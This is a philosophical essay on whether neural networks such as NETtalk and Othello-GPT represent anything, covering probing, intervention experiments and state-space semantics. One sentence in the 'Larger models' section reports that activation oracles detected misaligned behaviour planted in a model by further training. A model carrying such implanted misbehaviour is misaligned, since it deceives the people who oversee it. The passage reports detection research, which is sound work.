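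Dennett's definition of explicit representation, as Chandler reports it, requires a physically structured object in a functionally relevant place in the system, an interpretation of that object, and a mechanism for reading it. Chandler notes that people generally don't want to count connection weights as explicit representations, because the information in them cannot be true or false for the system or enter into its further reasoning. The hidden activity is a better candidate, because it lies on the only path from the letters to the outputs, and the second layer of weights could count as the mechanism that reads it. But it is disputed whether this activity has an interpretation beyond the labels that researchers give it.

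Dennett calls information implicit if it follows logically from something the system represents explicitly, and tacit if the system acts on it without explicitly representing anything that implies it. The rules of arithmetic are tacit in a pocket calculator. The rule for the soft "c" is also tacit in NETtalk, since the network stores no premises from which it would follow.

The philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio (1994) accept that a network can embody knowledge of a domain without explicitly representing it, but they still call connectionist networks deeply representational. These claims are consistent if the first is about the weights and the second is about the activations. Clark and Toribio were answering researchers who wanted to do without inner representations altogether, and they thought the choice between "representational" and "non-representational" was too crude. They saw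 a continuum, with many degrees and types of representation between a simple causal link and a string of symbols. They use the word "knowledge" more broadly than Cummins, who would say only that the weights hold inexplicit information.

### Haugeland's three conditions

To decide what counts as a representation, Clark and Toribio turn to an essay of 1991 by John Haugeland. On Haugeland's account, a system uses representations if it meets three conditions:

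1. It has to coordinate its behaviour with features of its environment that are not always reliably present to it.
2. It copes with their absence by having something else stand in for them and guide its behaviour.
3. The stand-in belongs to a general scheme, which allows many related states to stand in for many related things in a systematic way.

A flower that turns towards the sun only while light falls on it does not meet the first condition. Someone walking to a shop in the next street does, and must rely on something other than the sight of the shop.

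NETtalk does badly on the first condition because all seven letters it uses stay in the window until it has produced a sound. When it pronounces the "c" of "cat", it does not have to store the "c" or predict the "a". This is partly because of how its makers chose to present the text. A network that received one letter at a time would have to keep some trace of the "c" until the "a" arrived, and that trace would stand in for a letter no longer there.

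Some relevant facts lie outside the window, such as the grammatical role of "read" in many sentences. Sejnowski and Rosenberg found that a network with an eleven-letter window reached 97.5% on the common words, compared with 95% for the seven-letter one, so more distant letters evidently help. But NETtalk has nothing to stand in for these facts, because its hidden activity depends entirely on the current window and does not carry over to the next. NETtalk therefore fails Haugeland's second condition in the one place where it meets his first.

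No phoneme enters NETtalk when it reads a new text, so a defender of representation might reply that the sound is the absent feature. But the letters in the input window usually determine the sound, and NETtalk's task is to produce it rather than to adjust to one that already exists elsewhere, so the sound is not absent in the way that the shop is.

As for the rest of the second condition, the hidden pattern certainly guides behaviour, since the letters can affect the outputs only through it. It is harder to say what the pattern replaces while the letters are still present. William Ramsey objects that many supposed representations are only links in a causal chain. Tonneau, reviewing Ramsey's book, thinks the same doubts apply to every concept of internal representation.

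NETtalk does best on the third condition, since similar letter-to-sound correspondences tend to have similar hidden patterns. These patterns do more than record the letters, because they bring "c" and "k" together when the two share the sound /k/, which a bare record of the letters would not do. Haugeland distinguished recording from representing, as Roth explains in *Haugeland on Representational Genera*. A photograph of a written description of a dog records the text, and a reader could recover the description from it, but the photograph does not itself describe a dog.

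Thornton (1994), in *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation*, urges caution about such clusters because Steven Finch and Nick Chater had found linguistically meaningful categories of the same type by statistical analysis of text, without a network. Rosenberg's letter counts, which reproduced much of the order among NETtalk's vowels, support a similar caution. These findings are relevant to how much the network has discovered, but they do not count against the third condition, which requires only that the states form a system, wherever their order came from.

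### Problems that call for a stand-in

Clark and Toribio call a problem "representation-hungry" if it is hard to see how anything could solve it without inner stand-ins. They describe two kinds. One involves things that are absent, non-existent or merely possible, such as planning next year's holiday or working out what would have happened if the train had been late. The other involves features whose physical signs are complicated and varied. Valuable things, for instance, have no shape, colour or weight in common. Anything that picks them out has to treat very different objects alike, and sometimes very similar objects differently. Clark and Toribio think a system does this by forming inner states that group its inputs by the feature that matters rather than by how they look.

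NETtalk's problem looks more like the second kind. It is not of the first kind, for the same reason that NETtalk fails Haugeland's first condition. "Cell" and "sit" begin with the same sound although they have no letters in common, while "cell" and "tell" differ by only one letter but begin with different sounds. No single mark on the page distinguishes the letters pronounced /s/ from the others.

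Some examples of this call for a stand-in, but the hard and soft "c" does not. Suppose a network has no hidden units, and each letter adds a fixed amount to the total input of the output unit for "velar". With invented weights, a "c" in the middle adds 1, a "k" in the middle adds 5, a following "a" adds 1 and a following "e" subtracts 3. The total is 2 for "ca" and −2 for "ce", so the unit is on in "cat" and off in "cell". The total for the "ke" of "keg" is also 2, so the unit is on there too. The direct connections set the "velar" unit correctly without any inner state that stands for "hard c".

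They cannot manage every feature. In NETtalk's output code, the first sounds of "thin" and "cell" are fricatives, but those of "chin" and "tell" are not, since /t/ is a stop and the code treats the "ch" sound as an affricate. Let *T* and *C* be the amounts that a "t" or a "c" in the middle position adds to the total for "fricative". Let *H* be everything that the rest of the window adds in "thin" and "chin", including the threshold, and let *E* be the same for "tell" and "cell". An output unit is above 0.5 only if its total is positive, so to get all four words right the network needs

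$$T + H > 0, \qquad C + E > 0, \qquad C + H < 0, \qquad T + E < 0$$

Adding the first two inequalities gives *T* + *C* + *H* + *E* greater than zero, and adding the last two gives the same sum less than zero. No weights can satisfy both, so a network without hidden units will get "fricative" wrong for at least one of these words, however long it trains. The program might still choose the right phoneme using the other output units.

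Two hidden units remove the difficulty. One has a weight of 4 from "t" in the middle, a weight of 4 from "h" as the next letter, and a threshold weight of −6. Its activation is about 0.88 when both letters are present and 0.12 when only one is. The other is built in the same way for "c" followed by "e". If "fricative" receives a weight of 6 from each hidden unit and has a threshold weight of −3, its activation falls on the correct side of 0.5 for all four words. The first hidden unit responds to the spelling "th", for which NETtalk has no input unit. This is a small example of what Clark and Toribio have in mind, although in the real network this function would probably be spread across many units.

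### The network without hidden units

Haugeland's conditions give a clearer result for the version of NETtalk without hidden units. The first condition fails again, because the letters are just as available to the network as before. The second now fails outright, because only connections lie between the letters and the outputs. The output units stand for features such as "velar", and the synthesiser depends on them, but the designers chose those meanings, and the outputs are the network's response rather than something inside it that guides the response. The articulatory code is a general scheme, but the designers supplied it too.

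This network would get part of its 82% score by giving each letter its most frequent sound, but its direct connections can also use context, as the calculation for "velar" shows. The 5,278 connections therefore embody a good deal about English spelling, although the network has no inner states. In Clark and Toribio's sense of "know", it knows part of a domain without representing what it knows. It is not a case of quasi-intentionality, which requires inner states.

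The higher score with hidden units suggests that only part of the pronunciation task is representation-hungry. How large a part depends on how the network receives its letters, because a physical sign that is complicated for one system may be simple for another. If the designers had added an input unit for every combination of a middle letter and the one after it (29 × 29 = 841 units), a network without hidden units could have gotten "fricative" right in all four words, because "th" would have had its own unit.

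The need to combine inputs is also not enough to show that something represents. The light on a staircase often has two switches, one at each end, and comes on when exactly one of them is up. As with "fricative", adding the effects of the switches could not produce this behaviour, so electricians run two wires between them. Few people would say that those wires represent anything. Unlike NETtalk's hidden patterns, though, the wires do not belong to a general scheme. The case for calling NETtalk's patterns stand-ins therefore depends on Haugeland's third condition as well as on the difficulty of the task.

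### Robots, insects and a steam engine

Clark and Toribio were answering researchers who had built or described systems that behave sensibly and seem to have no need for representations. Wheeler's *For Whom the Bell Tolls?* uses robots to explain how such systems differ from those that rely on representations. Shakey, an early robot, built a symbolic description of its surroundings, used it to plan its actions, and then carried them out. It operated in a few rooms with static blocks, whose faces had different colours to help it find the edges. In a changing world, such a robot has to keep its description up to date and work out which changes matter, which can easily take too long to compute.

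Rodney Brooks's robots had no central description of this sort. Brooks built them in layers, each connecting sensors to action for one type of behaviour, such as avoiding objects or exploring, and added new layers only once the earlier ones worked. One such robot, Herbert, had fourteen layers and wandered through the halls of MIT collecting empty drink cans. Brooks argued that a robot does better to keep consulting the world than to consult a model of it. The approach still allows some kinds of representation. Wheeler mentions a robot by Franceschini and colleagues with a layer that constantly maps nearby obstacles relative to the robot's heading, though it doesn't store the map or use it for anything else.

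Randall Beer and John Gallagher gave each of a simulated insect's six legs a network of five units and used a genetic algorithm, a procedure modelled on natural selection, to find weights that made the insect walk. The units had connections in both directions, so activity could circulate. Each network received its leg's angle from a sensor. The sensors always worked in some runs, never worked in others, and worked only some of the time in the rest. Insects with networks from the last group could walk without the sensors but walked better with them.

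These insects come closer to Haugeland's first condition than NETtalk does, because the network sometimes loses the signal from the leg and has to continue without it. Its rhythm then continues by itself, but this does not obviously make the rhythm a substitute for the missing signal, although one could describe it that way. Five units producing one repeated movement are also hardly a general scheme.

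Wheeler uses later work by Brian Yamauchi and Beer to support the sceptical case. They evolved networks that produced sequences of outputs in response to triggers. The networks did most of their processing while their activity was still changing, and often never reached a stable state. Representations are difficult to find in such a network because a representation ought to be a state that other parts of the system can detect and use.

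The best-known example is Tim van Gelder's (1995), the governor that James Watt used to keep a steam engine at a constant speed. An engineer could have designed a device that measured the speed, compared it with the desired speed, calculated a correction and adjusted the valve. Watt's governor has instead a spindle that turns with the engine and two hinged arms with weights on the ends. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, and when it slows down they drop and open it. If θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical and ω the speed of the engine, then

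$$\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2} = (n\omega)^2 \cos\theta \sin\theta - \frac{g}{l}\sin\theta - r\frac{d\theta}{dt}$$

where *n* is the gear ratio, *g* the acceleration due to gravity, *l* the length of the arms and *r* a friction constant.

Van Gelder argues against saying that the angle of the governor's arms represents the speed of the engine, because the two correspond only when everything is steady. With arms half a metre long, the equation gives a steady angle of about 44 degrees at 50 turns of the spindle a minute and about 54 degrees at 55 turns. If the speed jumps from 50 to 55, the arms are still at 44 degrees for a moment, so their angle doesn't match the new speed. Meanwhile, the angle is changing the speed through the valve. Van Gelder thinks that the equations for this mutual influence explain how the governor works, and that calling the angle a representation adds nothing.

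William Bechtel disagreed, arguing that the angle of the governor's arms stands in for the engine's speed because it carries information about the speed and the valve uses it to do its job. The disagreement is partly about the word "stand-in", since Bechtel's stand-ins don't have to stand in for anything absent. The governor clearly fails Haugeland's standard, because the engine's speed acts on the arms all the time.

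### Does the reply cover NETtalk?

Clark and Toribio's main reply to the sceptics is that these tasks never needed representation. The engine is always connected to the governor, and the can is in front of Herbert when the robot reaches for it. These devices can manage without stand-ins, but that is no evidence that someone could plan a holiday without them. The reply convincingly blocks the step from a few tasks to cognition in general, but it doesn't show that every harder task requires representation.

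A sceptic could argue that NETtalk needs representations no more than a centrifugal governor does. The letters act on the hidden units, which act on the outputs, just as the engine's speed acts on the governor's arms, which act on the valve. The signal is present throughout in both cases. If only problems about absent things were representation-hungry, Clark and Toribio's reply would class NETtalk with the governor.

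The governor and NETtalk differ on the second kind of problem. The governor responds to one quantity, and its arms settle further out the faster the engine runs. NETtalk has to respond alike to "th" and "ce" but differently to "ch" and "te", and the patterns it uses to do this belong to a system that covers its whole task. To that extent, there is more reason to call its hidden patterns representations than the governor's arms. The case is strongest where pronunciation depends on combinations of letters. Direct connections could have handled many of the letters. The standard network uses its hidden layer for these too, but only because its designers gave it no other route, so the hidden activity for these letters is not evidence that the task required a stand-in.

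Yamauchi and Beer's results don't count against NETtalk either. It has no loops, so the same window always produces the same hidden pattern, and the output units receive exactly that pattern. Wheeler agrees that it is natural to describe ordinary trained networks as turning input representations into output representations, but he attributes this partly to their designers, who restrict what the networks can do and decide in advance what the inputs and outputs mean. In the evolved robots he prefers, no one assigns such meanings to the sensors and motors, and researchers have to interpret the inner activity afterwards. NETtalk's designers decided in advance that its inputs would stand for letters and its outputs for articulatory features. This makes it easy to read whatever lies between them as being about pronunciation, so the ease of that reading is poor evidence that it is correct.

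## How can one tell whether a network uses an internal state or merely contains it?

Sejnowski and Rosenberg produced their tree of letter-to-sound correspondences by clustering NETtalk's hidden activity, but no part of the network takes the tree as input. The grouping it shows might help determine which sound NETtalk produces, or it might be a by-product that only cluster analysis reveals. To find out, we need an account of what it means for a network to use a state as a representation, and an experiment whose result could support either possibility.

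### Ramsey's challenge

In *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey (2007) recalls being a graduate student at the University of California, San Diego, in the mid-1980s, when connectionist modelling was taking off there. When he asked how the units inside a network functioned as representations, people often shrugged and replied, "what else could they be doing?" In a 1997 article, he argued that connectionist explanations would lose nothing if people stopped calling hidden units and weights representations.

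Ramsey's job description challenge is to explain how a state that is called a representation serves as one in the system that contains it. Theories of content usually omit this explanation, because they assume that a representation is there and explain what gives it its meaning.

*Representations gone mental* (Morgan, 2013) illustrates Ramsey's challenge with a physiologist who announces that kidneys use representations to filter blood. The physiologist could explain the filtering by describing nephrons and hormones, but we would still wonder what the word "representation" had added. In everyday thinking, a representation is about something, can be wrong about it, and affects behaviour in a way that depends on what it is about. Ramsey wants a mechanical explanation of how an inner state does all this without an interpreter inside the system.

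He thinks that classical programs meet the challenge but that hidden units usually don't. The symbols in a classical program often form a model of some domain, such as a family tree, from which the program can work out relationships that nobody entered. He calls hidden units receptors, meaning states that respond reliably to some condition and then cause something else to happen. The infrared sensor in an automatic tap is also a receptor. It responds to hands and turns on the water, which is the job the handle does on an ordinary tap, and we can understand how the tap works without saying that the sensor "recognises" hands. A hidden unit in NETtalk that is active for the hard "c" and raises the "velar" output would be the same sort of receptor.

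Dretske set a stricter test. On his theory, a state that responds to some condition comes to represent it if evolution or learning gave the state its role in the system because of that response. This would exclude a window that shatters when a rock hits it, and it might include NETtalk's hidden patterns, since training shaped their effects. Ramsey replies that people can exploit a reliable connection without using it to represent anything. Someone might plant a tree where its shadow will fall on a bench at the hottest time of day. The shadow's position depends on the sun's, and the planter relies on that, but only to keep cool. Someone who used the same shadow as a sundial would use it to represent the time.

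Ramsey thinks many connectionist models may turn out to work as models of the mind, in which case psychologists will have moved back towards behaviourism without noticing.

### Replies on the network's behalf

Morgan objects that Ramsey's conclusion doesn't follow. Even if being a receptor isn't enough to make something a representation, a receptor may still be one for another reason. Fruit flies have temperature-sensitive neurons that help them avoid heat. Like the tree, these neurons provide protection from heat, but they may also give the fly information about where the heat is.

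Calvo Garzón and García Rodríguez (2009), in *Where is Cognitive Science Heading?*, look for the further reason in the relations among all of a network's hidden patterns, which they think mirror relations in the world. They quote Ramsey's objection that clustering reveals a scheme of representation only to someone who already assumes that the hidden units represent. Their reply depends on whether similarity can determine what a state is about.

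Patricia Churchland used NETtalk to illustrate how psychology might revise its theories until they reduced smoothly to neuroscience and no longer mentioned contents. The philosopher Bernard Kobes argued that the network instead suggests a theoretical reason for psychology to relate states to contents. Sejnowski and Rosenberg's three networks, which had different weights but nearly identical cluster trees, illustrate what that reason might be. A psychologist who described only the weights would need a separate explanation of why each network pronounces the "c" in "cat" as /k/, but describing the hidden patterns by their letter-to-sound correspondences would allow one explanation for all three.

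That is a real gain, but Ramsey could accept it. Some taps have infrared sensors and others have foot pedals, and "something that responds to the user and opens the valve" describes both without mentioning content. The three networks may likewise share only a pattern of response.

The most direct attempt to meet the challenge for deep networks, which have many hidden layers, is Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*. Poldrack concedes that reliable response is not enough. Cells in the pancreas respond to blood sugar with electrical activity much like that of neurons, and few philosophers would say that they represent it as brains represent the contents of thought. Besides a match in structure between the network and the world, he points to two features that the states of networks and brains have:

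- They can do their job when their usual cause is absent. Researchers who stimulated selected neurons in a mouse's visual cortex made the mouse behave as if it had seen something that was not there.
- They can misrepresent. A change to a picture of a panda that no human would notice can make a network label it a gibbon. Poldrack counts this as an error because the network's training objective was to classify images correctly.

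NETtalk and the tap both have these two features. If someone set NETtalk's hidden units by hand to the pattern for the hard "c" while the window was empty, the network would still output /k/. It also sometimes gets words wrong. Similarly, a dangling towel can set off the tap's sensor when there are no hands in the basin, and the owner will call that a mistake. Anyone who agrees with Ramsey about the tap will therefore want more than these two features.

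Poldrack also argues that any system that behaves intelligently must contain representations, because the world presents too many situations to memorise. NETtalk's window can hold 29⁷, or about 17 billion, different strings of characters. But the version without hidden units had the same number of possible inputs, and it learned a good deal of English spelling with no inner states.

Knoll (2015), in *The Explanatory Role of Intentional Content in Cognitive Science*, adopts the rule of dropping content wherever an explanation loses nothing by it. Knoll thinks that many self-contained processes, including early vision, can be explained without content, whereas processes that other knowledge can revise need it. Knoll's main example of the second kind is human phonology. NETtalk also works with phonemes, but nothing outside the seven letters it takes as input can change its choice of sound, so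 by Knoll's rule it belongs with the self-contained processes.

### Reading a feature off the activations

Researchers can look for a feature inside a network by decoding. They train a second model, called a probe, to identify the feature from the network's activations. The feature might be, for example, the letter in the middle of NETtalk's window. If the probe succeeds on new cases, the activations carry information about the feature, but the network may not use that information.

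A small example with invented numbers shows how a network can contain a state without using it. Suppose two hidden units each have a weight of 3 to the "velar" output, which has a threshold weight of −1.5. For the "c" of "cat" their activations are 0.9 and 0.1, and for the "k" of "kit" they are 0.1 and 0.9. A probe that subtracts the second activation from the first gets 0.8 for "c" and −0.8 for "k", so it identifies the letter every time. But the "velar" output adds the two activations. Its total is 3 × (0.9 + 0.1) − 1.5 = 1.5 in both cases, which gives an activation of 0.82, so the difference that the probe detects has no effect on the output.

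Hidden patterns in the real NETtalk can differ in many such idle ways. A pattern can vary in 80 dimensions, but it affects the outputs only through 26 weighted sums. Whatever the weights are, the pattern can therefore change in at least 80 − 26 = 54 independent directions without altering any output. A probe can read information along those directions as easily as along the others. Sejnowski and Rosenberg's clustering also included differences along those directions, so two correspondences may lie far apart in the tree because of differences that do not affect the outputs.

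Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish four properties that people tend to confuse. A state may carry information, the information may be useful for the system's goals, it may be in a format the system could use, and the system may actually use it. The retina's output carries useful information about which object someone is looking at, but the brain has to process it further before it is in a usable format. A rat's brain might hold information about the texture of a maze's walls in a usable format, although the texture doesn't help the rat find the food.

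Researchers often treat information as usable if a probe can extract it by a weighted sum, since a later layer of the network could do the same. The letter in the two-unit example passes this test because different output weights could have read it, although the actual weights don't. Baker and colleagues stress that decoding can show only that a network could use the information. When they informally polled visitors to their poster at a 2024 conference, some said that they thought of representations as states that a system uses but relied on a weaker notion in their publications, and nobody reported the reverse.

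The input that a unit responds to most strongly does not always show what the unit does. Morgan describes a network that Sidney Lehky and Terrence Sejnowski trained to extract the shape of objects from their shading. Some of its units responded much like the "edge detectors" of the visual cortex, but they helped to determine how the surface curved. Lehky and Sejnowski concluded that finding out what such a unit does requires looking at its role in the whole network as well as the inputs that activate it.

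### Changing the state

Changing an internal state directly tests whether the network uses it. Researchers change the state, keep the input the same, and see whether the behaviour changes as it should if the state has the proposed content. Neuroscientists have done this with monkeys that judge which way a field of dots is moving. Altering activity in a brain area called MT changes the monkeys' judgments, which is much of the reason for saying that MT represents motion.

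A similar test on NETtalk could start from the averages behind the clustering. Let **m**(hard) be the average hidden vector for "c" pronounced /k/, and **m**(soft) the average for "c" pronounced /s/. The network reads "cat", and before the hidden activity **h** reaches the outputs, a program replaces it with

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \mathbf{m}_{\text{soft}} - \mathbf{m}_{\text{hard}}$$

The same change could be made to the hidden pattern for the "k" of "kit" and the "g" of "gate". Three hypotheses about the difference between hard and soft "c" make different predictions:

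| Hypothesis | "cat" | "kit" | "gate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network contains the difference but doesn't use it | "cat" | "kit" | "gate" |
| The network uses it as a difference between the sounds /k/ and /s/ | "sat" | "sit" | "zate" |
| The network uses it as a general mark of softness, for "c" and "g" alike | "sat" | "kit" | "jate" |

The second row has "zate" because /k/ and /s/ are both unvoiced, so changing one to the other leaves voicing alone. The same change turns /g/, the voiced partner of /k/, into /z/, the voiced partner of /s/. A general mark of softness would instead give "gate" the first sound of "gem", and it would leave "kit" unchanged because "k" has no soft sound.

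The arithmetic largely settles the result in advance. The change adds the same amount to each output's total whichever letter is in the window:

$$E_i(\mathbf{h}') = E_i(\mathbf{h}) + \sum_j w_{ij}\,(m_{\text{soft},j} - m_{\text{hard},j})$$

The added sum is the average total for a soft "c" minus the average total for a hard one. Since NETtalk learned to pronounce both, adding it must on average lower "velar" and "stop" and raise "fricative". We should therefore expect results close to the second row, which means that the network uses the difference as a difference in sound.

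This result does little to challenge Ramsey, who never denied that hidden units cause things. NETtalk's hidden layer is one step away from the outputs, and the designers decided what the outputs stand for. Pushing the hidden pattern towards /s/ and getting an /s/ is therefore rather like tripping the tap's sensor and getting water. A stronger test would use a network with a good deal of processing between the state and the output, and a feature that nobody had labelled.

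### The Othello experiment

Kenneth Li and colleagues carried out such a test in 2022, and Goldstein and Levinstein use it as their main case study. Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The trained model tended to give high probability to legal moves, even though there are far too many possible games to memorise.

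They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or blank from the model's activations. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time, or about one square per board. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the probes could have been this accurate even if the model did not use the board state. A sufficiently powerful probe could have recovered the list of moves from the activations, learned the rules during its own training, and computed the position from them.

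Li and colleagues tested this possibility by editing the activations to change the encoded colour of a square, then letting the remaining layers run as usual. For example, if Black opens at F5, there are black discs on D5, E4, E5 and F5 and a white disc on D4, and White's legal replies are D6, F4 and F6. Suppose an edit turns E5 white. If the model uses the board, F6 should become unlikely, because it no longer traps a black disc. C5, E3 and G5 should become likely, because each now traps a black disc against E5. D6 and F4 should stay likely. If the model contains the board without using it, the edit should leave its predictions much as they were.

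Goldstein and Levinstein report that the interventions changed the model's predictions to fit the edited board, so that it predicted moves that were illegal in the game it had received. This happened even with boards that no legal sequence of moves could produce. This is much better evidence than NETtalk could provide, because nobody had given the model a code for squares, and the edit had to pass through further layers that turned a position into a set of moves.

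### Larger models

In 2025, two teams led by Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey extended this work to a commercial language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their method, as Goldstein and Levinstein describe it, graphs the intermediate steps by which the model turns a particular input into an output. They found that the model combined separately stored facts to answer some questions. It also used many of the same internal features for a concept in English, French and Chinese, and language-specific circuits handled only the last step of translation.

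In "On the Biology of a Large Language Model", features for a rhyming word became active before the model had written the line that would end with it. NETtalk failed Haugeland's first condition for representation because the letters it responds to are always present in its input. The unwritten rhyming word is absent in Haugeland's sense, so if these features guide the writing of the line, they are standing in for something that isn't there.

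Such a graph has to match the network's intermediate steps as well as its output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations at each layer. A list of pronunciations copied from NETtalk would be behaviourally faithful but would reveal nothing about the network's hidden units.

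Activation oracles, a method from 2026, return to decoding but use a much more powerful decoder. Adam Karvonen and colleagues trained language models to take neural activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. These oracles have detected misaligned behaviour introduced into a model by further training. Goldstein and Levinstein think this partly answers the worry about idle information, since nobody tells the oracle in advance which feature to look for. That seems too generous, because a language model can infer a great deal, and an oracle's correct answer may depend more on its own inferences than on anything the other model uses. Researchers still need to confirm an oracle's findings by intervention, just as they do with a simple probe.

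### Does a used state represent?

Goldstein and Levinstein test language models against five conditions taken from different theories of representation. A model's internal states should carry information about the world, affect its behaviour, take part in something like ordinary reasoning, match the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that probes show the states carry information, that interventions show they affect behaviour, and that Othello-GPT's success with new boards is evidence of reasoning. They conclude that the evidence for representation in language models is quite strong. They also allow that a system can meet the conditions to different degrees, and that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of them to a small extent.

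The best objection is that the automatic tap also passes the tests for information and effects. The sensor's state shows whether hands are there, and changing that state turns the water on or off as the content "there are hands here" would predict. Baker and colleagues add that a state's causal role doesn't settle its content. Researchers have known for decades that certain cells in a frog's brain respond to small, dark, moving spots and make the frog snap at them, but they still disagree about whether the cells represent food or small moving objects. A stroke could also change how the frog snaps without acting through any content.

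One way to tell is to apply Goldstein and Levinstein's condition about reasoning. The tap's sensor always has the same effect, whereas the effect of turning E5 white depends on the rest of the board. In the opening above, it rules out one move and allows three others, but in a different position it would affect different moves. Knowing that the state stands for the colour of E5 provides the kind of explanatory gain that Ramsey asked for, because someone who also knows the rules of Othello can predict all of these effects, even on boards that nobody has tried. Someone who treats the state as a relay has to list them one by one.

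The gain is smaller if the model itself works from a long list of narrow rules. In 2024 Lin and colleagues found signs that Othello-GPT chooses its moves this way, using thousands of such rules rather than a few general principles. The same year, Keyon Vafa and colleagues found that models can do well on standard tests even when their internal models of a domain are only partly coherent. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that such results may make a system's behaviour less like that of a mind. But the rules Lin and colleagues describe map board positions to moves, so they still use the board. They are evidence against the model reasoning about Othello in a unified way, but much weaker evidence against it representing the squares.

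NETtalk does worse by this standard. A given change to its hidden pattern adds the same amounts to the output totals in every word, so a list of 26 numbers predicts those effects completely. Calling the change "a shift from /k/ to /s/" conveniently summarizes the list but predicts nothing more. NETtalk certainly uses its hidden states to choose sounds, but the best reason for describing them by their contents is still that the same description in terms of letters and sounds fits all three differently trained versions of the network, while the lists of numbers would differ from one to the next.

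## Can similarity between internal states fix what they are about?

The three versions of NETtalk that Sejnowski and Rosenberg compared had different weights but arranged their hidden patterns in nearly the same way. The philosopher Paul Churchland based a theory of content, called state-space semantics, on arrangements of this kind. According to the theory, a state of a network or brain gets its content from its distances to the system's other states. NETtalk's pattern for "c" with /k/ would have its content because it is close to the pattern for "k" with /k/ and far from the patterns for vowels.

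### Content as a position

Churchland first presented the theory in terms of positions along the axes of a state space. He wrote in 1986 that the brain represents aspects of reality by such positions (quoted in Calvo Garzon 1999, *A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis*). Fodor and Lepore (1999), who criticise the theory in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, explain it with Churchland's example of faces. Each axis stands for a feature, such as nose width, and each face is a point. Faces that look alike lie close together. Churchland's drawing has three axes, but he guessed that people use at least twenty.

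Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, defend the theory and say it would explain why people largely agree about which things are alike, recognise a word faster just after a related one, and find some members of a category more typical than others.

This is why NETtalk seemed to support the theory. The three networks could share nearly all their contents if a pattern's content depends on distances, but would share none if it depended on the particular weights that produce the pattern. The distances also stay the same whatever labels researchers give the units.

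### An objection about axes

In their 1992 book *Holism*, Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that two points have comparable positions only if they lie in the same space. If one version of NETtalk has 80 hidden units and another has 120, a pattern in the first is a list of 80 numbers and a pattern in the second is a list of 120, so we cannot subtract one from the other to measure the distance between them. Giving both networks 80 units would not make their patterns comparable. Training starts from random weights, so the seventeenth unit of one network is no more likely to correspond to the seventeenth unit of the other than to any of the other network's units.

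Matching the axes by what they mean would require us to know when two axes have the same meaning. Laakso and Cottrell quote the objection that this is "just the old semantic identity problem back again". Fodor and Lepore later added that no two human brains have the same neurons with the same connections. If sharing a concept required the same axes, no two people would share one.

Churchland responded by changing the theory. In the 1998 version that Calvo Garzon discusses, a point's content depends on its position relative to the other points in the space, not on its position along the axes, and on its causal relations to stable features of the environment. To use relative position, Churchland needed a way to compare two networks without matching their units, and Laakso and Cottrell had provided one.

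### Comparing distances

Laakso and Cottrell give two networks the same inputs and record the hidden pattern that each input produces. Within each network, they measure the distance between every pair of patterns. They then correlate the two lists of distances. If $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the patterns for inputs *i* and *j* in one network, $e_{ij}$ is the corresponding distance in the other, and a bar marks an average, the similarity of the two networks is

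$$r = \frac{\sum_{i<j}(d_{ij}-\bar d)(e_{ij}-\bar e)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i<j}(d_{ij}-\bar d)^2\;\sum_{i<j}(e_{ij}-\bar e)^2}}$$

With *m* inputs, each list has *m*(*m* − 1)/2 entries. NETtalk's 79 letter-to-sound correspondences would give 3,081.

This example uses invented activations for two networks, each with two hidden units. Unlike NETtalk's units, these can have activations below 0 or above 1.

| | "c" of "cat" | "k" of "kit" | "c" of "cell" |
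|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | (0, 0) | (3, 0) | (0, 4) |
| Network B | (0, 0) | (0, 3) | (−4, 0) |

The networks' unit activations differ for "kit" and "cell", but in both networks "cat" is 3 from "kit" and 4 from "cell", and "kit" is 5 from "cell". The lists of distances are identical, so *r* is 1. Network B's triangle is network A's after a quarter turn, and turning, shifting or reflecting a set of points leaves the distances between them unchanged. Doubling every activation in network B would make its distances 6, 8 and 10, and *r* would still be 1. The distances also fit the letters' spelling and sound. The two letters pronounced /k/ are the closest pair, the two instances of "c" come next, and the "k" of "kit" and the "c" of "cell", which share neither letter nor sound, are furthest apart.

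The networks need not have the same number of units. Calvo Garzon reports an example from Laakso and Cottrell in which a network with one hidden unit represents three things as 0, 50 and 100, and a network with two represents them as (0, 0), (30, 30) and (80, 0). The distances between the points are 50, 100 and 50 in the first network and about 42, 80 and 58 in the second, and the correlation between the two sets of distances is 0.91.

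### The colour experiments

Laakso and Cottrell tested the measure on networks that learned to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The data were readings of how much light each sample reflected at different wavelengths. In one experiment, every network had three hidden units, but the readings came in four codes, which Laakso and Cottrell compared to the senses of different species:

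- The "real" code gave the network 12 readings as numbers between 0 and 1.
- The "binary" code wrote the same readings as 96 binary digits.
- The "gaussian" code spread each reading over five input units.
- The "sequential" code left out the readings and gave the network only the sample's number in the list, from 001 to 627. The list was in order of colour, so the number still carried some information about the category.

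Five networks learned each code, starting from different random weights. A further experiment used the real and sequential codes and varied the number of hidden units from one to ten. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task.

| Networks compared | Correlation between distances |
|---|---|
| Same code, different starting weights | Above 0.87 |
| Real, binary and gaussian codes | Above 0.8 |
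| Same code, 3 to 10 hidden units | 0.93 on average |
| Real and sequential codes, later experiment | About 0.3 |

These results answer the objection about axes. Networks with three and ten hidden units have no axes in common, yet the measure can compare them and shows that they are very similar. The evidence about different "species" is weaker. Before any training, the real and gaussian codes already correlated at nearly 1 with each other, and the binary code correlated at about 0.6 with both. Only the sequential code was very different from the others, and its networks matched the others less well. Laakso and Cottrell think the figure of 0.3 was low because they trained these networks for less time.

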